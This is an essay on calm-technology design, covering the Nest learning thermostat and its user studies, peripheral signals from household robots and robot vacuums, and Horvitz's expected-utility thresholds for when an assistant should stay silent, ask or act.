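*PointAloud* (Gmeiner, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records architects' spoken thoughts as they examine a floor plan. Users of similar earlier systems often didn't know what the software had captured, and they found its feedback either disruptive or too subtle to notice. PointAloud shows live feedback beside the mouse pointer, including a sign that it has saved a new note. People usually look near the pointer, so checking takes little effort. The feedback was meant to be noticeable enough to reassure people that the software is capturing their speech, but too subtle to interrupt them.

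Twelve professionals compared PointAloud with a plain live transcript. They felt that PointAloud helped them more with using their spoken thoughts and keeping track of their design process, and they appreciated suggestions that didn't distract them. The comparison tested a set of features together, so it can't show how much the pointer display contributed.

Still, this display has an advantage over the webcam light. Speakers know what they just said and expect to see it, so missing or garbled text stands out immediately. This is closer to the engine noise in Weiser and Brown's example, where a fault disturbs something the person is already following. But it only helps speakers catch errors they can recognize from what they already know. PointAloud also uses a language model to summarize what people say, and the saved summary can be wrong even when the live transcript is correct.

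Peripheral signals therefore suit information that changes often and that people expect, such as the progress of a lesson or the capture of speech. They are much less dependable for rare errors, so a rare and serious fault needs a signal that interrupts. Bakker and colleagues want more technology to move into the periphery, but they make an exception for fire alarms, as Case does, and for actions that must not go wrong, such as changing a password.

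## The learning thermostat: a home system that acts without asking

Heating is a popular example of calm technology because everyone at home can feel the temperature in the background, without looking at anything. In *The Ambient Revolution*, an essay published by the design company IDEO, Case describes a coffee shop where her phone buzzes and the espresso machine beeps, while the heating and ventilation keep everyone comfortable without being noticed. She then praises smart thermostats, which adjust to when people are home, as a model for AI.

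An ordinary thermostat holds the temperature someone sets, while a learning thermostat also chooses some temperatures itself. The Nest went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when a standard programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. According to Yang and Newman's *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), the Nest was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States with machine learning.

### What the Nest learned and what it changed

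Google's *How Nest thermostats learn* explains how models up to the third generation build a schedule. On the first day, the thermostat starts a schedule and adds any temperature that someone sets. From the second day, it also uses how often people adjust it or walk past it to try to learn when they are home. After about a week it has a full schedule, which it then changes only after a pattern of at least two similar adjustments. Adjustments on two weekdays in a row change the schedule for all five weekdays, and adjustments on a Friday and the following Saturday change it for all seven days.

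The thermostat then runs the heating and cooling from this schedule. It learns how quickly the home warms, so it may start heating at 6 a.m. to reach 70°F by 7. If it senses that nobody is home, it overrides the schedule and switches to an energy-saving temperature. On the original Nest, this feature was called Auto-Away and came on after about two hours without movement near the device.

The thermostat does all of this with very little information. It registers that someone turned up the heat, but not whether they had guests, a fever or a new job.

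### A week of illness

Suppose a woman lives alone and works away from home on weekdays. It is winter, and she has had her Nest thermostat for more than a week. Its schedule lets the home cool to 62°F at 8 a.m., when she leaves, and warms it to 68°F at 5 p.m. On Monday and Tuesday she is ill, stays home and turns the heat up to 72°F at 9 a.m.

That is enough to change the thermostat's schedule for all five weekdays. On Wednesday the heating goes up to 72°F at 9 a.m. by itself, and she notices only that she is warm and didn't have to get out of bed. The thermostat has learned something wrong about her normal week, but for now it is doing what she wants.

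The next Monday she goes back to work, and at 9 a.m. the thermostat starts heating an empty home. If Auto-Away works, it lowers the temperature at about 10. Otherwise, the heating stays at 72°F until 5 p.m., when the schedule returns to 68°F. When she gets home at 6, the place may feel slightly warm, but she could easily attribute that to mild weather. She might not clearly notice the problem until she sees her heating bill or spends a day off at home.

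What she does next determines what the thermostat learns:

| Her correction | What happens to the schedule |
|---|---|
| Turns the heat down to 68°F at 9 a.m. on a single day off | Nothing, because one change is not a pattern |
| Does this on two weekdays off in a row | Every weekday changes to 68°F at 9 a.m. |
| Does this on a Friday and Saturday | All seven days change to 68°F at 9 a.m. |
| Sets 62°F from her phone at 9 a.m. on two working days in a row | Every weekday goes back to 62°F |
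| Turns off the learning feature | Learning stops, but the 9 a.m. entry presumably remains |
| Deletes the 9 a.m. entry in the app | The wrong entry is gone |

The second correction looks right, but the thermostat still heats an empty home. She can feel the error only when she is home, and then she sets the temperature she wants for being there. To fix the schedule for working days, she has to know that the entry exists or think of checking from the office. Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* says that later learning doesn't change manual edits, so deleting the entry is the most reliable remedy. It also says that a new thermostat includes every adjustment in its schedule at first, so a single sick day in the first week could have caused the error.

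The example applies Google's published rules literally. A real Nest might respond differently, because Google does not explain in detail how the thermostat weighs patterns.

### What users made of it

Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 US households between February and September 2012. In ten of the households, one person also kept a diary for three weeks about comings and goings, changes to the thermostat and reactions to it. Most participants were happy with the Nest overall, largely because it was attractive and easy to control from a phone. Nine people, many of whom kept regular hours or steady temperatures, thought it learned their settings well enough, but eight thought the learning worked badly.

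Several users had expected the Nest to work out a sensible schedule but found that it had only memorized their adjustments. One man had turned the temperature down for his visiting daughter, who was pregnant and disliked the heat, and the Nest treated this as a daily preference. He had been pleased with it in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the researchers. Another household had already stopped using theirs.

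Errors about whether anyone was home were just as confusing. A software developer in Arizona was working at home when Auto-Away came on and the temperature rose to about 80°F. He turned the feature off but didn't trust this to work, so he walked past the thermostat once an hour for six hours. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day while he was out. He regretted turning Auto-Away off but left it off because he expected it to go wrong again.

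People also drew the wrong conclusions from what they saw, or had no way to check their conclusions. When Auto-Away stopped coming on in one home, the owner suspected he had told the thermostat too often that he was still there. Months later he decided it was in a bad place to detect movement. Another man deleted some unwanted entries from his schedule, and the Nest then stopped learning. He never found out why and thought it was probably his fault.

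Many participants found workarounds. One erased his schedule and started again, with no more than three adjustments a day. Others checked the schedule for strange entries or wrote their own. But 18 of the 19 people in charge of the thermostats were men, and the participants were mostly affluent and keen on technology. Other households might have put less effort into correcting the schedule.

Participants often couldn't tell whether the Nest saved energy. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away sometimes failed to turn on while everyone was out, which wasted energy. The clearest savings came from people who studied the Energy History, a record of when the system had run. One man saw that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day, so he raised the setting by one degree, which cut the running time to six or seven hours.

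### After the novelty wore off

This attention did not last. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, returned to nine of the Nest households 12 to 21 months after installation. Many participants couldn't remember when they had last looked at the schedule or the Energy History. One said the thermostat had "kind of faded into the background", which is close to what designers of calm technology aim for.

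When the researchers asked everyone to look at their current schedules and records, people in four of the nine households were surprised by what they found. One couple's Nest had cooled the house over a weekend when they were away, though the husband had seen on his phone that it was in Away mode when they left. Another couple believed their two thermostats were adjusting to their needs, but one thermostat had no schedule. Yang and colleagues thought the participants would not have noticed these problems without the interviews, and questioned whether a thermostat should fade into the background.

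This looks like a mild form of automation complacency. One man, who hadn't checked his Nest for about a year, said he had faith in it because it was computerized and fancy, and because it lit up when he put his hand near it. A woman who learned that hers had been running in an empty house said she might start checking it, then admitted she wouldn't.

Measurements of energy use are mixed. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall* describes a field pilot in Washington State from 2013 to 2015, in which the average home saved a significant amount of energy but results varied widely. The Nest also seemed to change how the heat pumps cycled on and off, so its learning may not account for all of the savings. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) cites a 2021 study which found that smart thermostats alone did not save energy, partly because users overrode them.

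### Rogers's case for engagement

Yvonne Rogers, a researcher in human-computer interaction, anticipated this kind of trouble in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (2006). She argued that computers are bad at inferring what people want because daily life varies too much and motives are hard to detect. For example, a television that switches on when someone looks at it will also switch on when a reader stares into space. She thought that systems that respond to context would probably succeed only in highly constrained settings. Home heating is among the most constrained household tasks, and the Nest still treated a family visit as a routine.

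Her other objection would apply even if the inferences were perfect. She asked whether people would become worse at learning, remembering and thinking if their surroundings did more of these things for them, and how designers should decide what to take over. She compared Sal, a character Weiser invented to illustrate ubiquitous computing, to Victorian aristocrats with invisible servants. But Sal's alarm clock asks "coffee?" and waits for a yes, while the Nest changed schedules without asking.

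Rogers wanted a shift "from proactive computing to proactive people", with technology that engages people more actively in what they do. In one of her examples, the Ambient Wood, children explored a woodland with devices that let them hear the sounds of biological processes and collect readings to discuss later. She thought calm should no longer be the main goal, though she wanted to keep Weiser's idea that computers should appear when needed and disappear when not.

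The Nest supports part of her argument, since the people who saved energy were often those who paid attention. But exploring a wood is interesting in itself, while few people want to keep studying their heating. One participant treated his Nest schedule almost as a game, but his excitement faded within two months.

In reply to Rogers, Yang and Newman argued that a thermostat needs both intelligence and a small amount of engagement, which they called "constrained engagement". They proposed, among other things, letting users flag an exception so that the thermostat doesn't learn from it. The woman who was ill could have flagged Monday's change. But Yang and Newman admitted that people may not recognize an exception at the time, and on Monday morning she didn't know how long she would be ill.

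*Visions, Values, and Videos* (Nilsson, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) asked 28 members of the British public about the disagreement in six focus groups. Each group watched two deliberately exaggerated cartoons about food. In the "engaging" one, Paula gets recipe suggestions based on local ingredients, cycles to collect her groceries, gives leftovers to a food bank and cooks. In the "calm" one, Paul orders an imported fish from his self-driving car, a drone delivers it, and a robot cooks it while he watches television.

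Most participants strongly preferred Paula's version at first but became less certain once they compared it with their own lives. They liked the idea of giving food away but did not want to eat a stranger's leftovers, and they would not tolerate engaging technology that was inconvenient. Convenience appealed to them when it freed time for people they loved, though some feared that too much of it would make life dull and isolated. Nilsson and colleagues concluded that Weiser's and Rogers's visions can coexist if the technology fits into everyday routines without disrupting them too much.

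That seems right about what people want, but nobody in the study had to live with Paul's kitchen or catch its mistakes. Paul's robot assistant also contacts him to ask what he wants for dinner, which makes it more like the butler that Weiser rejected than like the Dangling String.

Rogers has since made room for both approaches. *Why it is Worth Making An Effort when Learning With GenAI* (Rogers, 2025) describes a trial in which 20 people used two AI assistants for simulated investing. One recommended what to do, while the other made users write out their reasoning and then commented on it. The second led to better outcomes, and users found the writing burdensome but worthwhile. They also liked the first, because it offered ideas they wouldn't have had. Rogers suggests putting less effort into some stages of a task and more into others.

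### Feeling the error without knowing the cause

Heating is a favorable case for calm technology. People at home feel when the temperature is wrong and can usually fix it by turning a dial, and a few hours of wasted heating cost little. But inadequate indoor temperatures can endanger vulnerable people, as Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026) note in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, a review of 541 studies. They also warn that low energy use can look like successful saving when a household is too cold.

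Even people who notice that a room is cold may not know why. The schedule may be wrong, the sensor may have missed them, or the boiler may have failed. The heating may also be working normally, since a room takes a long time to warm up after the thermostat responds. Sometimes the cause is outside the home, as with a program run by Ecobee, another thermostat maker, that automatically reduces settings when energy prices peak. People also can't always tell what a device does by itself from the word "smart". In *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a two-year study of 21 Taiwanese families, some participants used the word for water heaters and air conditioners that could not connect to other devices.

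The system has the same difficulty with people. Korus-Du and colleagues point out that a resident who overrides the heating may be correcting a bad prediction, caring for someone who is ill, settling a family disagreement or trying to afford the bill. A thermostat that learns only from the new temperature cannot distinguish these reasons. The researchers recommend that the system show residents how it has interpreted the situation, what it will do next, how long this will take and how to correct it.

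The current Nest does some of this. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* describes one mode that changes the schedule automatically and notifies the user, and another that only suggests changes for the user to accept or reject. Users can also erase what the thermostat has learned about their preferred temperatures. If this model picked up the same pattern from the week of illness, the woman might get a message that it had added an event to her schedule. She would still have to realize, while ill and glad of the warmth, that the new setting would continue after she went back to work.

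## Household robots: eight calm design rules and what happens in homes

Unlike a thermostat, a household robot moves around among the people it works for, so it can get in their way but also has more ways to show them what it is doing. In *Equanimity in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya describe what each of Case's eight principles would mean for a robot at home. They start with overstimulation, which already leads some people to take breaks from their devices, known as digital detox. They think technology shouldn't make such breaks necessary.

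### What the robot should do

Their model for using little attention is a waiter who serves coffee without interrupting the conversation. A robot should likewise stay in the background until it needs the user to step in, or until the user is already paying attention to it. A light on its head could show that it is still processing a request, so that the user knows to wait. The robot could also use the periphery of people's attention by showing where it is about to go with lights, a path projected on the floor or the direction of its gaze, so that they can keep out of its way without watching it.

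Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya prefer tones to speech because voice interfaces are often unreliable. A short, cheerful melody could mean that the robot has finished a task, and a sad tone could mean that it needs help. They make an exception for dangers such as a gas leak or an electrical fault, where the alert should come immediately and the user should not be able to override it. They recommend combining sound, light and even vibration for important warnings. For minor matters, such as lights left on or high energy use at peak hours, users could choose which notifications they get.

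The rest of the advice is less about attention. The robot should not make people feel judged or watched. It should work out of the box without an expert's help, and its error messages should explain how to fix the problem. It should also follow social norms, for instance by letting people out of a lift before it goes in, an example from *The Secret Life of Robots* by Rossi, Rossi and Dautenhahn (2020). Norms differ between cultures, so Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya recommend designing robots with the people who will use them. They also suggest an off switch to meet the principle that technology should work even when it fails.

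They report no experiments of their own. They argue that short experiments could test each principle separately, and they cite existing studies, though not all of these fit well. For example, they support the first principle by citing a paper for its findings on balancing the user's autonomy with the robot's help, but the paper's title is about estimating physical workload in human-robot teams.

Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya acknowledge that research on transparency, meaning how well people understand what a robot is doing and why, has mostly taken place in laboratories where one person gives the robot full attention. A calm robot is meant for people who are doing something else. They call for studies of divided attention, but they suggest evaluating robots with the Godspeed questionnaire, which asks people for their impressions of a robot. A pleasant robot could score well on it while making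 mistakes that nobody notices.

### Turn signals and turning heads

Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya cite research from the University of Texas at Austin for their advice on showing the robot's path. The research supports using gaze much more strongly than using lights. The university's robots kept meeting people head-on in hallways, and both would stop. The researchers first tried car-style LED turn signals, but participants could not understand them, according to *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018).

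In *Unclogging Our Arteries*, Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) compared the turn signals with a head on a screen that turned toward the side the robot was about to move to. An earlier test in a busy student building had suggested that this would work. Two of the researchers walked toward strangers while looking either where they were going or the opposite way. They bumped into, brushed against or had to dodge 30% of the strangers when they looked where they were going, and 49% when they looked the other way.

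In the robot experiment, each participant walked once down a 17.5-meter test hallway while the robot came from the other end. The robot signaled when it was 4 meters away and changed lanes at 2.75 meters, which left people little time to react to the lane change alone. It always moved to its left. People in North America usually pass on the right, so anyone who missed the signal and followed this habit would end up in front of the robot. If the two came within a meter of each other, the robot stopped and the researchers counted a conflict.

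All 11 people who saw the blinking lights came into conflict with the robot, compared with 8 of the 16 who saw the head turn. The groups were small, and the researchers discarded data from eight other people because of a software failure, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to chance.

The lights may work better in a home. The same group had found earlier that people understood the turn signal without explanation once they had seen the robot use it while turning. A family living with the robot would soon see this, but a visitor might not. The head turn needs no demonstration, but it still failed half the time with people who were walking straight toward the robot and had no other task.

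### Movement as a signal

A robot can also signal with the way it moves. Researchers call a robot's motion legible if an observer can infer quickly and confidently what the robot is going to do. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, describe the observer's belief with this formula:

P(g | s) = exp(−C(s, g) / λ) ÷ Σ exp(−C(s, g′) / λ)

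Here s is the movement the observer has seen so far, and g is one possible intention, such as passing on the left. C(s, g) is the cost of that movement for a robot with that intention, so a detour to the left has a low cost if the robot intends to pass on the left and a high cost if it intends to pass on the right. The sum is over all possible intentions, and λ represents the observer's inattention.

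Suppose a robot drifts left, and the drift has a cost of 1 if it intends to pass on the left and 2 if it intends to pass on the right. An attentive person with a λ of 0.25 would be 98% sure that the robot will pass on the left. A person with a λ of 1 would be 73% sure. Someone reading a message on their phone might have a λ of 5 and be only 55% sure. To make this person 98% sure, the robot would have to move so clearly to the left that the difference in cost was 20 instead of 1.

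The formula is an assumption about how people think, and the numbers are illustrative. But if it is roughly right, the busiest people, for whom calm technology is intended, get the least from a subtle movement.

Goyal and colleagues then tested several kinds of movement. Forty-five people walked back and forth along a hallway two meters wide, putting stickers on an easel at each end, while a robot repeatedly came the other way. In one version, the robot's movements made its destination clear. In others, they showed which side it would pass on, and in two of these the robot adapted to the side the person seemed to be choosing. Participants rated the two adaptive versions about 5.7 out of 9 for competence, compared with 5.1 for a robot that gave no deliberate signals and 4.6 for the one that showed its destination, which drew the comment "Ignored my location." People in a hallway can see where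 the robot is going, but they need to know how to get past it.

Participants also changed speed less abruptly when the robot showed on which side it would pass. But their answers about whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between versions. Perhaps people adjusted to the movement without thinking about it, as Weiser and Brown would have hoped, or perhaps the question made them think of the robot's destination instead of its path. In a second study, also with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted participants walk smoothly, though their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect this.

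This gives some support to Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya's idea that people can follow a robot's path at the edge of their attention. But a robot in a narrow hallway is in the way, so even a distracted person has a reason to keep track of it.

### When the robot is not in the way

A robot that comes up beside a busy person is much easier to miss. In *A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with "Busy" Customers*, Nukala, Sushma and colleagues (2025) had 24 people play a typing game on their phones while a robot waiter brought them a cup. The players knew it would come once in each round. When it arrived silently, waited ten seconds and left, 19 of the 24 failed to notice it. The robot behaved much like the waiter in *Equanimity in HRI*, but most of the customers didn't get their drinks. A short sound on arrival got people's attention.

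In the next part of the experiment, the robot brought two cups, made the same sound and then indicated which cup to take. In one version it bowed slightly and turned to bring the correct cup closer. Only 11 of the 24 participants took the correct cup, about the same as by guessing, and many did not notice the movements. When the robot combined the movements with a spoken instruction and a picture on its screen, 23 took the correct one.

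Sound was best for getting attention and the screen was best for explaining. Participants could look at the screen when they wanted, but they had to remember a spoken instruction until they were ready to act. The game may have exaggerated the problem, because it punished players for looking away, while restaurant customers don't mind a brief interruption for food.

*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) reports similar trouble with a delivery robot on the street. A moving flagpole meant to attract passers-by did not significantly increase engagement. The researchers then tried a sound that listeners tend to hear as negative, much like the sad tone that Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya suggest for a robot that needs help.

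*Assessment of Distraction and the Impact on Technology Acceptance of Robot Monitoring* (Maggi, Raggioli and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot in a setting closer to ordinary life at home. The researchers invited 18 people aged 53 to 82 into a room with a kitchen corner, a couch and a television. A humanoid robot called Pepper wandered around while each person did four everyday activities. During each activity, it approached twice to monitor the person, stopping for ten seconds at 2.5 meters and again at 1.5 meters. It did not try to start a conversation.

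| Activity | Average number of looks at the robot | Average time spent on the robot | Distraction, as participants rated it (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making coffee | 0.5 | 0.5 seconds | 7.1 |
| Reading news on a computer | 1.6 | 5.4 seconds | 9.8 |
| Talking on the phone | 3.2 | 10.3 seconds | 7.5 |
| Watching television | 4.6 | 15.4 seconds | 14.2 |

By the standards of calm design, this is a good result, since the robot did its job and hardly bothered anyone. It also suggests that busy people see little of what a robot does. People making coffee with their backs to the room looked at Pepper less than once on average, though it came up behind them and stopped twice. They would probably have missed a warning light on its head. But the study included no warnings or errors, and the participants, who were friends and relatives of the researchers, may have been unusually relaxed about the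 robot.

### What an off switch can't do

Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya keep mainly the off switch from Case's remedies for a device that fails. They write that robots will sometimes behave unexpectedly, so users need a simple, reliable way to shut them down. The robot Pepper has a button on its back, just below the neck, and the robot Tiago has one on its base.

A machine that can run into people needs an off switch. The Calm Tech Institute asks designers to consider whether a failed product will "default to a usable state" or break down completely. A robot that is switched off may be safe, but it can't do its work, whereas Case's stopped escalator can still be used as stairs. A motorized door that people can still push open by hand would be closer to the escalator.

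The switch also helps only someone who is near the robot and already knows something is wrong. The sad tone and clear error messages could alert them, but only to problems the robot has detected.

### The stuck vacuum and the skipped room

Robot vacuums show the difference well because they are common and usually work alone. Suppose a couple has one that cleans the kitchen, living room and bedroom at 10 a.m. every weekday, while they are at work. As *Equanimity in HRI* advises, it has a status light and plays a cheerful melody when it finishes and a sad tone when it needs help.

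On Monday the robot gets stuck under the sofa. Nobody is there to hear the sad tone, but the couple come home to an empty dock and crumbs in the kitchen. They pull the robot out, having lost one day's cleaning. On Tuesday a draft blows the bedroom door shut before the robot gets there. It cleans the other two rooms, plays the cheerful melody and returns to its dock, so everything looks normal that evening. If the door is often shut at 10 a.m., dust will build up in the bedroom so gradually that the couple may not notice for weeks.

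Worse, if hair jams the brush, the robot may drive over every floor in the home and pick up very little.

| | Stuck under the sofa | Bedroom door shut | Brush jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the robot can detect | It cannot move | It could not enter a room on its map | Possibly nothing |
| What the couple see that evening | An empty dock | The robot in its dock, as usual | The robot in its dock, as usual |
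| What is likely to reveal the problem | The missing robot | Dust in the bedroom | Dirt on all the floors |
| Use of the off switch | None, because the robot has already stopped | None | None until they discover the jam |

A robot getting stuck is a visible and annoying failure. Skipping a room is also a failure, but it is silent and disturbs nobody on the day it happens.

If the couple were at home, they might notice that the vacuum's noise never came from the bedroom, or that its motor sounded strained. People in the next room can tell roughly where a vacuum is without listening for it. But few people want to hear one while they are watching television. Rossi and colleagues recommend that a robot vacuum plan its work around people's habits so as not to cause discomfort. That is good advice for comfort, but the simplest way to follow it is to clean when everyone is out, and the couple then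 lose the only signal that could have alerted them to the skipped bedroom on the same day.

The robot could make up for some of this. If its map shows three rooms and it has cleaned only two, it can report the missed room instead of playing the melody for a finished job. A record in an app would not be enough, judging by the Nest owners who stopped looking at theirs. It would be better to follow Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya's rule and tell users when their attention is already on the robot. A skipped bedroom isn't urgent, so the message could wait until one of the couple empties the dustbin.

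A person who empties the bin every few days might even discover the jammed brush, since they would probably notice how little dust was inside. A dock that empties the robot automatically saves them this chore but removes the chance to notice.

A dusty bedroom does little harm, but the same kind of failure could be dangerous in a robot that checks on an older person. Rossi and colleagues point out that a robot's limited field of view makes it easy to lose track of someone who is moving around, and that the robot and the person may not be in the same room. If the robot contacts the family only when it detects a fall, its silence can mean either that all is well or that it hasn't seen the person for hours. A regular message with the time of the last sighting would let the family tell the difference, but it would give them one more thing to read, and they might stop reading it after a few uneventful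 months.

### Robots in real homes

Rossi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers had paid little attention to what robots do when they are not interacting with anyone, although a household robot would spend most of its day this way. Their paper is a research agenda, not an experiment. They leave open how a robot could know whether a person has understood its intentions when the two are not communicating directly.

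Studies in people's homes have mostly examined whether households accept a robot and keep using it. In 2006, Jodi Forlizzi and Carl DiSalvo published an early ethnographic study of how the Roomba robot vacuum fitted into homes and changed the way people cleaned. In 2013, Julia Fink and colleagues reported on a six-month study of nine households, each of which had been given a robot vacuum. They tracked how people used it, what they thought of it and whether it became a lasting part of their routines. Such research can explain why people stop using a robot. To find out how often a robot misses a room without anyone noticing, researchers would also need to compare its route with what the household believed it had cleaned.

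More recent home studies involve robots that deal with people more directly. For *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), researchers worked with ten families to plan how a mobile robot could remind them of their daily routines, based on who would be where and what else would be happening. The robot then spent four days in each home. Families welcomed the reminders, and parents especially liked handing some of the reminding over to the robot. Interviews also revealed tensions over timing and authority.

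Four days is too short for automation complacency to develop, but the parents' reaction suggests how it might begin. A parent who no longer reminds a child to pack a school bag depends on the robot to give the reminder every time. If the robot says nothing one morning, the parent may assume the bag is packed.

Amazon researchers went further in leaving a robot alone with its users. *Developing Autonomous Behaviors for a Consumer Robot to Hang Out Near People* describes a robot that stayed near members of a household several times a day for weeks, which the researchers call an "ambient experience". They could not directly control the robot or supervise the homes during the study. Trials like this last long enough for people to stop paying attention to the robot, so they would be good for testing whether people still notice its mistakes.

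Such tests are hard to arrange. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya note that long studies need access to private spaces and a long-term commitment from the people who live there. They also see weak demand for domestic robots, which gives companies little reason to pay for the work.

### Checking products against the principles

Having experts inspect a product is cheaper. Lochrie, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding calm in the context of smart toys*, examined how well this works. At the University of Lancashire, six experts in human-computer interaction spent two hours with five toys, including a programmable robot called Cue and a robotic ball from Sphero. The group played with the toys for half an hour and watched a promotional video about each. They then rated every toy against eight statements adapted from Case's principles and explained their ratings.

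The researchers had worded the statements as faults, such as "The technology in this toy becomes distracting during play." Six experts, five toys and eight statements made 240 ratings. Three of the researchers then read the explanations to see whether the experts had understood what they were rating:

| What the explanation showed | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The expert understood the principle and applied it | 119 | 50% |
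| The expert understood it but did not apply it properly | 50 | 21% |
| The expert misunderstood it | 30 | 12.5% |
| The expert had too little information about the toy | 30 | 12.5% |
| No explanation | 11 | 5% |

The statement about distraction caused 18 of the 30 misunderstandings. Lochrie and colleagues blame the word "distracting", which means little unless the setting is specified. Flashing lights that would spoil quiet play in a bedroom may not matter in a noisy playground. The confusion is still a serious problem for anyone measuring calm, because Case's first principle is about attention.

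The experts did better with features they could look for, such as whether a toy had more technology than it needed. They had more trouble judging whether a toy lets its user know that it is working properly, and seven of the 30 explanations for this statement showed too little information. One expert had programmed a toy and could not tell whether it had accepted the instructions. A child would have the same difficulty, so the expert's confusion may be evidence of a fault in the toy.

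The inspection was weakest at assessing what happens when the toys' technology fails. Lochrie and colleagues acknowledge that the session did not cover exceptional situations such as a low battery or a lost Wi-Fi connection, and they recommend that future inspections include them. When asked whether play would suffer if the technology ran out of power, some experts replied that they had not experienced this. However, an earlier analysis of the same session had found that many of the toys relied on an app and became plastic "ornaments" without it, which clearly breaches the principle that technology should work even when it fails.

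The Calm Tech Institute's certification is a commercial version of the same idea. Its 81 points cover six areas: attention, periphery, durability, light, sound and materials. An inspector can check many of these points on a new product in an afternoon, such as a light's brightness or a sound's harshness. It takes longer to learn what a household will overlook once a robot has worked well for six months.

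An inspector could at least stage some faults. For example, they might shut the bedroom door one morning in a home that has had a robot vacuum for a while, then ask the residents that evening which rooms the robot had cleaned.

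## Assistants that speak up unasked: when to stay silent, ask or act

A robot vacuum that finds the bedroom door shut can report it at once, wait for a better moment or stay silent. Software that reads someone's email or watches them write code has to make the same choice many times a day, and it can often do the task itself. The right choice depends on how likely the user is to want help and how serious a mistake would be.

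*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for when an assistant should stay silent, ask or act. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, wanted to combine agents with direct manipulation. His test case was LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's email software, Outlook. LookOut had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Each time the user opened a message, it estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something or look at their calendar. Depending on this probability, it stayed silent, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

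### Horvitz's rule

Horvitz compares four outcomes, because the software can act or not and the user can want the action or not. Each outcome has a utility, u, which is a number for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utilities are:

Acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Not acting: p × u(don't act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, unwanted)

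Let B be the benefit of a wanted action compared with doing nothing, and C the cost of an unwanted one. The two choices are equally good when p × B = (1 − p) × C, which gives the threshold:

p* = C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose an appointment added by the software saves the user 10 seconds if they want it, but takes 30 seconds to find and delete if they don't. The software should add it only if the estimated probability that the user wants it is above 30 ÷ (10 + 30), or 75%.

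The software can also ask. Suppose answering takes 2 seconds, users answer accurately, and the software acts only after a yes. Asking is then worth 10p − 2 seconds on average, which beats silence when p is above 0.20. Acting without asking is better still when the expected loss from mistakes, 30 × (1 − p), is less than the 2 seconds a question takes, so when p is above 1 − 2/30, or about 0.93. The software should therefore stay silent below 0.20, ask between 0.20 and 0.93, and act above 0.93.

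Now suppose the software also emails the invitation to a client, and a mistake takes five minutes (300 seconds) to sort out. The lower threshold stays at 0.20, but the software should act without asking only if p is above about 0.993.

| Probability that the user wants it | Stay silent | Ask | Act, if a mistake costs 30 | Act, if a mistake costs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −1 | −26 | −269 |
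| 0.50 | 0 | 3 | −10 | −145 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 7.5 | 8 | −5.5 |
| 0.995 | 0 | 7.95 | 9.8 | 8.45 |

The utilities change with circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window bothers people more when they are deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. Someone in a hurry loses more when the software does nothing, so the threshold falls. LookOut started with default values, but users could enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly.

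LookOut also timed its offers of help. Horvitz found that people spent more time on longer messages before turning to the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. If the user didn't answer its question, an animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz modeled this behavior on a "courteous butler", much like the one Weiser had objected to. He reports timing data from several users, but no test of whether LookOut's decisions helped them.

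### What the thresholds leave out

The rule treats each decision separately, which makes frequent questions look better than they are. At the lower threshold of 0.20, four out of five questions are about something the user doesn't want. The share of needless alarms in intensive care is about as high, so alarm fatigue is a risk. If the user starts saying yes without reading, asking offers no more protection than acting straight away.

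If a question took 8 seconds instead of 2, asking would never be the best choice in the first example. The software should then stay silent up to a probability of 0.75 and act without asking above it. A designer who cares mainly about not interrupting people might therefore build an assistant that does more on its own.

How much harm a mistake does also depends on whether the user notices it, so an assistant needs to be more certain before acting quietly than before acting visibly. LookOut displayed the appointment and let the user edit it before saving, so a wrong guess was easy to catch. An assistant that saved it quietly would interrupt less, but the user might discover the error only after turning down a real meeting to keep the time free.

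That certainty is hard to check. Software that acts exactly at the 0.993 threshold makes about one mistake in 150 actions, so it may run for weeks before its first mistake, and by then the user may have stopped checking.

There are also actions that an assistant shouldn't take, however sure it is. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's rule to agents built on language models, which can stay silent, ask, assist or act. It weighs the benefit of each option against interruption, questions, mistakes and lost privacy, but no benefit can outweigh a lack of authorization. If the agent doesn't know whether it has permission, it may ask for it but may not act outside the conversation. This seems right for spending money, for example, because a person may want a purchase and still object to software making it.

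### What an interruption costs

In the example, a question takes up only the time needed to answer it, but experiments suggest that interruptions take up more. In *Attention hijacked*, Hippolyte Fournier and colleagues at Lumière University Lyon gave people a Stroop task, in which they name the ink color of words that may spell a different color. Smartphone-style notifications appeared while they worked, and each one slowed their thinking for about seven seconds. The slowdown depended on how noticeable the notification was, what people had learned to associate with it, and how relevant it seemed.

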